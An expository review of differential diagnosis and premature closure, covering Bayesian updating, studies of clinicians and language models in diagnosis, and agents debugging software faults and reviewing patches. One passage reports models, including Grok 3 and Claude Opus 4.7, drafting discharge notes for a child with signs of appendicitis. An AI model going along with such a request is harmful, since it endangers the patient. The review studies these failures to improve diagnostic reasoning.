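A wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment, so doctors learn to make a differential diagnosis. They list the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, then use questions and tests to tell them apart. This guards against premature closure, which means stopping at the first diagnosis that fits.

*MTDiag* (2026) illustrates the difference with two models that question the same patient about a three-week headache. One model asks only about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache. No answer about screen time could have ruled out giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. The other model asks about symptoms of arteritis, and the patient has them.

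### How one test result changes the list

Suppose a doctor thinks this patient has a 70% chance of tension headache, 20% of migraine and 10% of giant cell arteritis. A blood test for inflammation comes back high in 95% of people with arteritis and in 10% of people with either of the other two. (All of these numbers are invented for the example.) Bayes' rule gives the probability of each diagnosis $H_i$ after a result $E$:

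$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)} .$$

For a high result, the three products in the denominator are 0.070, 0.020 and 0.095, which add up to 0.185.

| Diagnosis | Before the test | Chance of a high result | After a high result | After a normal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tension headache | 70% | 10% | 38% | 77% |
| Migraine | 20% | 10% | 11% | 22% |
| Giant cell arteritis | 10% | 95% | 51% | 1% |

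A high result moves arteritis from the least likely diagnosis to the most likely, but only because the doctor gave it a nonzero probability beforehand. If the doctor had mentioned arteritis but given it a probability of zero, tension headache would have started at 78% and migraine at 22%, and the same result would have changed neither.

The test also has to distinguish between the rival explanations. If 60% of people with each of the three conditions report stress, then this patient's report of stress leaves the probabilities at 70%, 20% and 10%. Even the blood test leaves the odds of tension headache versus migraine at 3.5 to 1, whatever the result.

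*MedClarify* (2026) describes an agent that uses a ranked list of diagnoses to choose its follow-up questions. It reports that the confidence scores don't need to be exact for this, as long as they put the candidates in a sensible order. Deciding when to stop asking and start treating is harder, because it depends on how likely the top diagnosis is. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) found that some models include a plausible diagnosis among their four candidates but spread their confidence poorly over the alternatives.

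The calculation assumes that the list is complete and that the patient has exactly one of the conditions on it. If the real cause is a brain tumour, which isn't on the list, the three probabilities will still add up to 100%. Patients can also have two diseases at once. *CLIMB* (2026) tests models on such patients. GPT-5.6 found the disease whose symptoms came up first in the consultation about twice as often as the other one, even though the prompt told it not to stop at one diagnosis. This is possibly because the model treats diagnoses as mutually exclusive, so that evidence for one counts against the other. Requiring confidences to sum to 1, which helped GPT-4.1 on questions with one right answer, could make this worse.

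### Trials with doctors and students

Getting doctors to reflect on alternatives has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an experiment by Mamede and colleagues in which conscious deliberation made residents (doctors in specialist training) more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. The extra time alone may explain the residents' improvement. The review also reports that Sherbino and colleagues found no effect from cognitive forcing, in which doctors learn to stop and reconsider in situations that invite a known bias.

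Reflection looks more helpful when researchers choose cases that are likely to mislead doctors. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* summarises an experiment in which 36 junior doctors studied six cases and then diagnosed eight more as fast as they could. Four of the eight resembled earlier cases but had a different cause, and the second-year doctors tended to be misled by the resemblance. When the doctors then worked through four cases using a structured reflection method, they got more diagnoses right (p = 0.006). But everyone used this method last and without the earlier time pressure, so practice or extra time could explain some of the gain.

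*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) describes an experiment in which 186 students diagnosed fictional cases, either from first impressions or with guided reflection. Students in the guided reflection groups were prompted to give alternative diagnoses and evidence on both sides. Neither a short nor a long version of the prompts improved accuracy. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, reflection made students more accurate at diagnosing skin conditions but didn't improve their calibration, mainly because their confidence hardly changed.

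Students may gain less than residents because they can name a rival diagnosis without knowing which finding would rule it out. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* reports data that fit this idea, from 12,400 practice cases completed by 1,066 students. Students scored 51% higher on ordering tests and 50% higher on justifying their diagnosis in the cases they got right than in the cases they got wrong, but only 12% higher on building the list of rival diagnoses. These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because the gap for the list was about half the size of the other two relative to how widely the scores varied. The results are also correlations, and a student who knows more medicine will do better at all three tasks.

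Nearly all of this evidence comes from written or simulated cases. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that the same is true of research on doctors' thinking in general.

### Models that answer too early

A model can be given every rival diagnosis and still answer too early. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,050 cases, each with ten candidate diagnoses and about 26 findings on average. The findings arrived one at a time, and after each one the model could wait or give a final answer. Three other models had marked the point at which the findings first ruled out all but one candidate, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

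Qwen3-8B answered before that point in 99.1% of cases. Larger and newer models did so less often, but some kept waiting after they had enough evidence, or never answered. The researchers also turned on thinking mode in seven of the models, and all seven answered early more often. The table shows four of the seven, without and then with thinking.

| Model | Answered too early | Accuracy when it answered | ECE |
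|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% → 99.7% | 10.9% → 11.3% | 0.654 → 0.898 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% → 99.6% | 59.2% → 13.9% | 0.550 → 0.879 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% → 94.1% | 72.9% → 36.8% | 0.313 → 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% → 97.3% | 70.5% → 28.5% | 0.368 → 0.397 |

The ECE here is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned internally to the ten candidates, not from stated confidence. Much of its rise probably follows from the early answers, since a model that answers after only a few findings will often be wrong. Even so, more reasoning did surprisingly large harm, given that thinking mode helped in the number game. One difference is that a wrong guess in the number game didn't end the episode, so a model never had to decide whether it had enough evidence to answer.

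When the researchers made models wait until the marked point to answer, accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points on the cases the models had answered too early. Real clinics have no such marker, so Feng and colleagues built a system that checks the evidence a model cites for its diagnosis before letting it answer. Accuracy rose by 12.0 to 51.1 points across five models. The system also gives the model a reference work for telling similar diseases apart, so the gain can't be attributed to the checking alone.

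In these cases, the model received the evidence whether or not it requested it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models that had to request each item themselves, in 20 difficult blood-cancer cases with three rounds each. All 32 did worst on differential reasoning, averaging 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for the diagnosis itself. Models that requested more of the available information were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69), though a better model may both request more information and interpret it better. In the last round, models obtained only about a quarter of the available information, and several requested just one or two items before answering.

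Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 were still not fully right in the third round. Braitsch and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the third round demanded a more specific diagnosis, and half of the diagnoses that were right in the first round lost full credit too. Correction rates also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initial errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

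### Naming a danger and acting on it

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested how models respond when the right diagnosis isn't on the list. They removed the correct option from 250 exam questions, mixed these with 250 intact ones, and told five models that they could decline to answer. On the altered questions, the models picked a wrong option about 70% of the time. Adding an instruction to abstain unless highly confident reduced this to 48%. Grok 3 improved most but also answered fewer of the intact questions correctly. The other four models' accuracy on intact questions fell by only about one percentage point on average across this exam and a second one.

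This prompt changed the rule that connects confidence to action rather than asking for alternatives, and it left many errors. Handler and colleagues also tried a similar instruction on 191 questions that doctors had written to lure models into unsafe advice. All five models still gave unsafe advice on more than half of the questions.

Two of their examples suggest why listing rival explanations may not help. In one, a patient described hand tremors with almost no context, and Grok 3 replied with a detailed differential diagnosis and interim advice. This still counted as premature closure because the model should have asked for more information first. In the other, a user described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and asked for notes discharging the child from the emergency department. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the discharge, even in some replies that named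 appendicitis as the leading diagnosis.

### Direct answers against lists, critics and second looks

The most direct test of a counter-hypothesis prompt on misleading cases comes from Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*. Six models, all at least two years old, interviewed a simulated patient in 1,273 exam cases. In one version the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient was convinced of a wrong explanation and kept stressing whatever supported it, without leaving out the contrary facts. Zuo and colleagues then tried three prompts on the misleading version:

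- **All-inclusive** tells the model to "consider all relevant medical aspects" before responding.
- **Bias-aware** tells it to watch for bias in what the patient says.
- **Step-by-step** tells it to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions.

| Model | Neutral patient | Misleading patient | All-inclusive | Bias-aware | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.9% |
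| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 69.5% | 63.3% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 54.0% | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 29.6% | 32.8% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 39.8% | 37.3% | 33.0% |

Only the all-inclusive prompt helped every model, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro regained about half of the points they had lost with the misleading patient, but GPT-3.5 Turbo regained only about an eighth. The result resembles Lord and colleagues' finding that a warning about bias helps less than a prompt to think more broadly. But Zuo and colleagues don't report the prompts' effect with a neutral patient, so the gain may not be specific to misleading cases. The models also had to give their final answer as a single letter without explanation, which left them no room to weigh alternatives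 at that point.

Having a second model make the diagnosis worked much better for most models, but probably because the second model, o1-mini, is better at these cases. When o1-mini read the consultation and made the diagnosis, accuracy with the misleading patient rose by 10 to 39 points for five of the six models. When it interviewed that patient itself, o1-mini scored 85.1%. For GPT-4o, the strongest of the six, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.8% when o1-mini made the diagnosis.

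Asking for a list may also make the first choice worse. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 radiology cases to GPT-4. It got 15 right when asked for one diagnosis. When asked for five in order of likelihood, it put the right one first in 13 cases and somewhere on the list in 16. These differences are too small to establish that lists reduce accuracy, but the same lists score 65% or 80% depending on whether only the first entry counts or any entry does.

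Spitzer and colleagues gave these outputs to radiologists. Compared with radiologists who worked without help, those who saw the five-item list were 2.5 points more accurate, which could be due to chance, while those who saw step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis were 12.2 points more accurate. When the first entry on the list was wrong, radiologists still adopted it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for a wrong single answer. The two formats were wrong on partly different cases, which may explain some of this gap. Still, the alternatives evidently didn't make these radiologists more suspicious of the first entry.

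The same scoring problem affects the best-known result for a devil's advocate. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo in several roles on 16 cases that doctors had misdiagnosed, with five runs per case. A "junior resident" gave a first diagnosis, a devil's advocate challenged it, and the resident then named the most likely diagnosis and one alternative. The first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs. After the discussion, one of the two diagnoses was right in 51 to 61 runs, depending on which other roles took part.

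That overstates the critic's effect. The resident was prompted to make swift assumptions, which helps explain the zero, and it got two chances at the end but only one at the start. Extra guesses alone can raise a score substantially. The three doctors used for comparison got 13 of 48 diagnoses right on their first answers, and 23 when their two further suggestions also counted. All three versions of the discussion included the devil's advocate, so the researchers did not test how the resident would have done if simply asked for a second diagnosis.

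Lv, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Like a Clinician*, did separate the critic from the rest of their system. They used GPT-4.1-mini on 1,000 heart-disease cases and added one component at a time:

| System | Main diagnosis right | Match with the full list of diagnoses (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 74.1% | 32.0% |
| With a patient profile | 75.4% | 39.0% |
| With a planner as well | 86.7% | 44.5% |
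| With a debate for and against as well | 86.3% | 47.5% |

The planner considers several lines of investigation, states what it expects each step to find, and plans again if the result conflicts with that expectation. It also brings in search and specialist roles, so the expectations alone don't account for its 11-point gain. The debate that follows changed the main diagnosis too rarely to matter, for better or worse. It helped more with the full list, which has about 14 diagnoses per patient in this data set, perhaps because the debate is partly meant to remove weakly supported entries. *VeriDx* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another system. Removing the step that checks rival diagnoses had a comparatively small effect on accuracy, while removing the check on whether the model was ready to stop led to early answers and too little investigation.

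These comparisons measure accuracy, not calibration. For models that diagnose patients, the closest evidence that listing rival explanations improves calibration is still the small gain Byun and colleagues found with medical images.

### A panel with a challenger

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic of these tests. It turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into consultations that begin with two or three sentences about the patient. The diagnosing model has to request all other information, and each visit and test adds to a bill based on US hospital prices. A second model has the full case file and provides only the information requested. If the original report doesn't mention a test, the second model generates a plausible result.

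The MAI-DxO system has one model play five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of three diagnoses with probabilities and updates it after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks the tests that best distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger looks for signs of anchoring, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could refute the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship objects to poor-value tests, and Dr. Checklist checks the output for errors.

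| System, all using o3 | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, the single panel produced a statistically significant saving but no statistically significant gain in accuracy. The panel significantly improved the accuracy of most weaker models.

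The design doesn't isolate Dr. Challenger's contribution. The variants change the budget, the permitted actions and the number of panels, but none removes only the challenger. The model on its own also had a minimal prompt that didn't mention cost, so simply telling it to avoid expensive tests might have produced some of the saving.

Nori and colleagues examined cases where the panel and the plain model disagreed, and credited both Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger with making the panel look for contrary evidence. In their main example, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The plain model kept pursuing antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer and solved the case for $795. However, Dr. Hypothesis, rather than Dr. Challenger, raised the possibility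 of a toxin in the first round.

In one published transcript, the panel's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, followed by Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare blood-cell disorder. Dr. Challenger said that bone involvement could reverse the order, but agreed to a cheap blood test for IgG4 first. The result was normal, and the panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease to first place and IgG4-related disease to third. This is a small example of the Bayesian calculation, and Erdheim-Chester disease was already on the list before Dr. Challenger spoke.

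### The cost of more tests

A longer list of possible diagnoses can lead an agent to order more tests. Suppose an agent adds ten rare diseases to its list and tests for all of them, and each test has a 5% false positive rate. If the errors are independent, a patient with none of the ten diseases has a 40% chance of at least one false positive. If a disease has a prior probability of 1% and its test catches 95% of cases, a positive result raises the probability to only 16%. The patient may then face a biopsy or a scan for a disease they probably don't have.

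Nori and colleagues could not measure how often their system raises false alarms, because none of their patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. A system that always suspects serious disease could do well on these cases but badly in an ordinary clinic. The test prices they use are also only a rough measure of pain, risk and delay. Too little testing does harm as well. Among the plain models, those with lower testing costs were generally less accurate, and Nori and colleagues suggest that weaker models cost less because they never consider the diseases that would have needed a test.

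Testing one step at a time can reduce the cost without shortening the list of explanations. On the 56 most recent cases, the panel was right 83.9% of the time whether it asked questions and ordered tests in batches or one by one, but going one by one cut the average bill from $5,084 to $3,991. An early result can make a later test unnecessary. However, a patient who gets tests one at a time may wait longer for treatment and have blood drawn more often.

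## Debugging and the review of finished code

Rival explanations are easier to test in software than in medicine. A programmer can often reproduce a fault, change one thing and see whether the fault goes away, without putting a patient through more tests. But once an agent has written a fix, someone has to judge whether it works, and a reviewer who can't run the tests that would settle this has to judge mostly by reading the code. Researchers have studied agents at both stages.

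### How hypothesis-driven debugging works

*Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (2025) describes debugging as a loop. A developer proposes a cause, predicts what an experiment would show if that cause were right, runs the experiment, and keeps or rejects the cause. Language models can run the same loop, using debugger commands or small code changes as experiments. The loop works best when the developer has at least two possible causes in mind, because they can then choose an experiment that distinguishes between them.

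*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the steps with a test case in which the system is an online shop made of many small services that call each other.

1. The symptom is that the "cart" service is failing. Its error rate has risen from 1.7% to 32.5%.
2. One possible cause is a fault inside cart. A rival is that cart can no longer reach the "inventory" service, which it asks about stock.
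3. If the fault is inside cart, its connections to inventory should still succeed. If inventory is unreachable, cart's logs should show refused connections, and the requests arriving at inventory should dry up.
4. The experiment is to search the logs and count inventory's requests.
5. One agent found 1,291 log lines about refused connections, and inventory's requests had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to none. That eliminates a fault confined to cart.

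The inventory service reported no errors because it received no requests that could fail. An agent that looks only for errors will therefore identify the cart service as the cause, and two published agents did. One followed a fixed procedure that didn't include reading the logs. The other followed the chain of calls and inspected the calls each service received, a method that can't detect a service that has stopped receiving them.

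Several debugging systems are designed to consider more than one possible cause. The agents in *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (2026) write a hypothesis with a confidence score for each suspicious piece of code, then test each hypothesis by exploring the code. *kAgent* (2025), which repairs crashes in the Linux kernel, pairs each possible cause with a plan for fixing it, then criticises and ranks the pairs. In *Hypothesize-Then-Verify* (2026), a small model drafts a deliberately broad list of possible causes and a verifier judges each one independently. *FVDebug* (2025), a tool for finding faults in chip designs, keeps at least three competing explanations and includes the weak ones in its final report, which guards against discarding the true cause early.

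### Where the search goes wrong

Agents that trace faults can fail by stopping too soon. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) examines 100 failed diagnoses by a single agent. In 57 of them, the agent settled on a surface symptom before it reached the true cause. In another 35, its answer included the right cause but ranked it below others. In the other eight, it found evidence for the right cause but left that cause out of its answer. Listing more possible causes might have helped in the 57 cases, but it would not have helped in the 35 where the agent had already listed the right one.

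Riddell and colleagues found that four failures best predicted a wrong diagnosis: anchoring, repeating steps without progress, picking evidence arbitrarily, and failing to drop a claim that later evidence contradicted. A correct answer was at least 15 percentage points less likely when the model judging the transcripts labeled anchoring as present. This is a correlation, and a confusing fault could cause both the anchoring and the wrong answer.

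The models had to give three hypotheses for every fault, even when the evidence supported only one or two, and they often struggled to come up with the rest. The extra guesses did much better than random picks only in the larger system. In the smaller one, Qwen3-32B's first guess named the right location in 36% of cases, and at least one of its three guesses did in 52%, a gain of 16 points. There were about ten possible locations, so picking two of the other nine at random after each wrong first guess would have added 14 points. In the larger system, counting all three guesses raised the model's accuracy from 7% to 22%, while random picks would have added only three or four points.

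An agent can also find the right evidence and misread it. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) classified the mistakes in 154 failed diagnoses, 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with Qwen3.5-plus. Each failure could contain several mistakes.

| Mistake | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Misread which side of a call the data described | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Never tested the link it claimed between two services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
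| Trusted the loudest anomaly without separating cause from symptom | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Made no comparison with the period before the fault | 26.0% | 51.9% |

The monitoring agent in Anthropic's incident made the fourth mistake when it interpreted a count of zero as good news. Lu and colleagues also list "anchor lock", in which an agent keeps an early hypothesis despite later evidence against it. A general request for alternatives targets anchor lock, but most of the mistakes in the table need a specific check. Their prototype with such checks raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 points in every combination of agent, model and test set they tried.

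### One line of inquiry or several

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a study of hardware repair. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) used 100 solved problems from technical forums, covering electrical, hydraulic and mechanical faults. A simulated user answered the model's questions based on what the original poster had reported before the solution appeared.

One system has a role that interviews the user and another that keeps a weighted list of possible causes. A third role, the Counterfactual Investigator, names an observation that would weaken the leading cause and asks about it. In one example, a water pump sometimes fails to start, and the possible causes are a faulty pressure switch and a worn starting capacitor. The system can ask whether the motor hums or stays silent during a failed start, because a hum counts against any explanation in which the motor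 gets no power.

Gemini 3.8 Flash ran each method three times on every case. A diagnosis must name the right component and the right failure to score 100, and one that is only in the right subsystem scores about 75. The last column shows the score of the best cause each method recorded, whether or not the method chose it.

| Method | Causes recorded | Questions asked | Final score | Best recorded cause |
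|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 4.3 | 0 | 67.3 | 81.2 |
| Weighing rival causes, no questions | 4.5 | 0 | 67.5 | 81.0 |
| Up to five questions | 4.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 | 83.3 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 21.0 | 2.5 | 61.5 | 84.0 |
| Full system | 9.0 | 5.2 | 79.2 | 89.2 |

Telling the model to weigh rival causes made no difference when it couldn't ask questions. This was a weak test of the counter-hypothesis prompt, because the direct answers already mentioned 4.3 causes on average and the prompt added almost no alternatives. Letting the model both weigh rivals and ask questions raised the score to 72.8. The full system scored about seven points higher than the method with up to five questions, although the two asked nearly the same number. Choosing better questions may explain some of that gap, but the full system also made more calls to the model and checked its final choice in a separate step.

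Tree of Thoughts, which branches into many lines of reasoning and prunes the weak ones, recorded the most causes but got the lowest score. The best cause on its list would have scored 84.0 on average, so it lost 22.5 points by choosing worse ones. The full system lost 10.0 points this way. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since the user sometimes can't supply the observation needed to decide between causes.

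Marozzo and Liò also removed parts of their system one at a time. Without the counterfactual critique, the system's score fell from 79.2 to 74.0, and the score for the best recorded cause fell from 89.2 to 85.5. The critic therefore seems to help partly by leading the system to evidence for causes it would otherwise have missed. Removing follow-up questions lowered the score by 4.2 points, while removing the numerical updates to the weights lowered it by only 0.7. These are differences of a few points on 100 cases, and the 95% interval for the full system alone runs from 72.7 to 83.7. Gemini investigated the cases, played the user and marked the answers, so some of its quirks may have affected all three jobs. But when GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5 investigated instead, the full system still led the version that weighs rivals and asks questions by six to eight points.

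The studies of software faults compare whole agents instead of individual instructions. Lu and colleagues ran nine agents, all using Qwen3.5-plus, on 500 faults in a train-ticket system. The table includes seven of the agents.

| Agent | How it investigates | Right service named | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Open-ended, each result shapes the next query | 79.6% | 1,512,000 |
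| ThinkDepth.ai | The same | 79.2% | 1,744,000 |
| AIQ | The same | 77.6% | 1,516,000 |
| TaskWeaver | Follows a fixed plan | 65.2% | 672,000 |
| RCLAgent V2 | Many sub-agents, each checking one step in isolation | 53.4% | 773,000 |
| GoS | Fixes its hypotheses at the start and tests only the most credible | 48.2% | 92,000 |
| OpenRCA | Commits as soon as it can give an answer | 46.6% | 364,000 |

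GoS has rival hypotheses but never tests them, and it did about as well as OpenRCA, which commits at the first opportunity. RCLAgent V2 follows many lines at once, but its sub-agents can't use each other's findings. The three best agents redirect their search based on what they find. They also read 16 to 19 times as many tokens as GoS, so the table can't show whether they did better because they redirected the search or because they read more. Token use doesn't fully explain the results, though, because RCLAgent V2 used more tokens than TaskWeaver and did worse.

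Having the same agent work longer looks even less promising. The best agents took more rounds in failed runs than in successful ones (62.7 against 51.3 for Claude Code), probably because hard faults take longer and end in failure more often. Switching ThinkDepth.ai from Qwen3.5-plus to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its accuracy to 90.0% and reduced the number of rounds it used.

Bi and colleagues reached a similar result with newer models on 90 faults from eight public collections. Their simple set-ups, which leave the investigation to the model, named the right component first in 65% to 77% of cases. Five published agents with hand-designed procedures did so in 16% to 53%. Several of these agents have separate expert roles, and one has its roles vote, so spreading an investigation over several roles doesn't guarantee a better answer. The weakest simple set-up put a package of evidence into one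 call instead of using a loop, and asked for up to five candidates. It still beat the best published agent by 12 points. But a loop did help with some faults. With GPT-6 Luna, the single call missed 26% of cases in all three attempts, compared with 14% to 16% for the set-ups that could run their own queries.

Raising the reasoning effort made the models query more services, but it added only two to four points of accuracy and took 1.5 to 4 times as long. A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, queried fewer services than GPT-6 Luna and scored 14 to 18 points higher. Bi and colleagues observe that the extra queries mostly didn't change the model's answer. Their results don't prove that fixed procedures cause the lower accuracy, because nobody removed the procedure from one of the published agents and ran it again.

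None of these studies compares the same software agent, on the same budget, with and without an instruction to consider rival hypotheses. The hardware study comes closest, and its benefit came when the rival hypotheses were used to choose which question to ask, as one would expect from the rule-discovery games.

### What Anthropic recommends

Anthropic already advises developers to use competing hypotheses. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, its guide to running several copies of its coding agent together, warns that "a single agent tends to find one plausible explanation and stop looking". For an app that exits after one message, the guide's sample prompt starts five agents to investigate different hypotheses, try to disprove each other's theories, and record any consensus. According to the guide, an explanation that survives this debate is much more likely to be the real cause.

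That is a reasonable design argument, but the guide offers no measurements to support it. Five copies of one model may share a mistaken assumption, which their consensus would then repeat. The guide also warns that token use grows with the number of agents, and suggests starting with three to five. The feature is experimental and off by default.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* makes a similar recommendation for research tasks. Its sample prompt asks the model to "develop several competing hypotheses" and to record its confidence in its notes as it goes, "to improve calibration". Again, the page gives no data to support this advice. It also recommends asking the model at the end of a prompt to check its answer against stated criteria, and says this reliably catches errors in code and mathematics.

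The same page also gives the opposite advice for some models. Claude Opus 5 checks its own work without prompting, so instructions to verify can make it check too much, and Anthropic advises deleting them. When Claude Opus 4.6 deliberates too long, Anthropic suggests telling it to "choose an approach and commit to it" unless new information contradicts its reasoning. A prompt that corrects one model's tendency to stop early can therefore make another model slow and expensive, so developers should retest the prompt when they change models.

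### Will this patch work?

Debugging ends with a patch, and then the agent's focal hypothesis is that the patch works. Kaddour and colleagues tested how well agents judge this on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of demanding changes to real software. The reference solutions change 107 lines in about four files on average, and tests that the agent can't see decide whether its patch succeeds. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors, each wrote patches. New agents built on the same model then estimated the chance of success at different points:

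- Before the work, the estimating agent saw the task and could read the existing code.
- During the work, it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the coding agent's steps.
- After the work, it saw the finished patch. A standard reviewer judged whether the patch was correct, while an adversarial reviewer had to look for bugs first.

The estimating agents had read-only access, so they could follow the code but not try out a change of their own.

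| Model and true success rate | Estimate | Mean | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | 70% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | Standard review | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | Adversarial review | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 99% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | Standard review | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | Adversarial review | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
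| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 64% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | Standard review | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | Adversarial review | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Adversarial review reduced overconfidence, expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score for all three models. It also reduced confident errors. Standard reviewers rated 72% of the failed patches as at least 70% likely to succeed, compared with 45% for adversarial reviewers.

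The remaining errors are large. Someone who ignored the code and predicted the model's average success rate for every patch would get a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5. Every estimate in the table is worse than that, although the person would need to know the success rate in advance.

A patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, shows adversarial review at its best. To make a new identifier available in search results, the patch added one line to the list of fields that the program fetches. The standard reviewer noted that the line matched those for similar identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer traced the data further and found that a later function, which assembles the output, would still leave the identifier out. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

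This was a good objection by the standard of the debugging loop, because it made a prediction that anyone could check against the output. But Kaddour and colleagues also describe a patch that added a missing method, which the standard reviewer gave 92% and the adversarial reviewer gave 85%. The adversarial reviewer found only "minor concerns" that it judged wouldn't affect the main use, but this patch also failed.

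### Seeing more of the work didn't help

Estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than standard reviews for all three models, even though the reviewers also had the patch. For Claude Opus 4.5, the AUROC was 0.64 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.78) for the estimates and 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) for the reviews. Intervals that wide can't establish a difference for any one model, and the three comparisons aren't independent because they use the same tasks.

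Still, the pattern fits anchoring on a plausible patch. In one task, the coding agent had to support a new dark-mode setting in the browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, that the coding agent would need an exact internal name it couldn't look up. The reviewer who saw the finished patch found its logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. A reviewer could be told to write down the main risks before opening the patch, though the study didn't try that order.

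Estimates made during the work show that ECE can be low even when agents can barely tell which patches will fail. Confidence fell as the reviewers saw more of the work. Claude Opus 4.5's mean estimate went from 58% to 37% and then 17%, and GPT-5.2-Codex's ended at 47%. At their best, these estimates had an ECE of 0.19 for both models, lower than adversarial review achieved. But AUROC at those points was close to chance, at 0.52 for Claude and 0.53 for GPT. Claude's confidence fell more on patches that went on to succeed (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). Lower estimates still improved ECE because most patches failed.

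### A uniform shift for one model

Kaddour and colleagues checked whether adversarial review had the same weakness by comparing how much it lowered the standard reviewers' estimates for working patches and for broken ones.

| Model | Fall when the patch worked | Fall when the patch failed | p-value | AUROC, standard → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
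| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence in working patches about as much as in broken ones, so its better ECE came from lower ratings overall. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered their ratings more for broken patches, which is consistent with a selective shift, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only 22 working patches from Gemini and 27 from Claude, a few unusual ratings could produce a gap of this size. Claude's AUROC after adversarial review was 0.64, with an interval from 0.51 (barely better than chance) to 0.76 (quite good).

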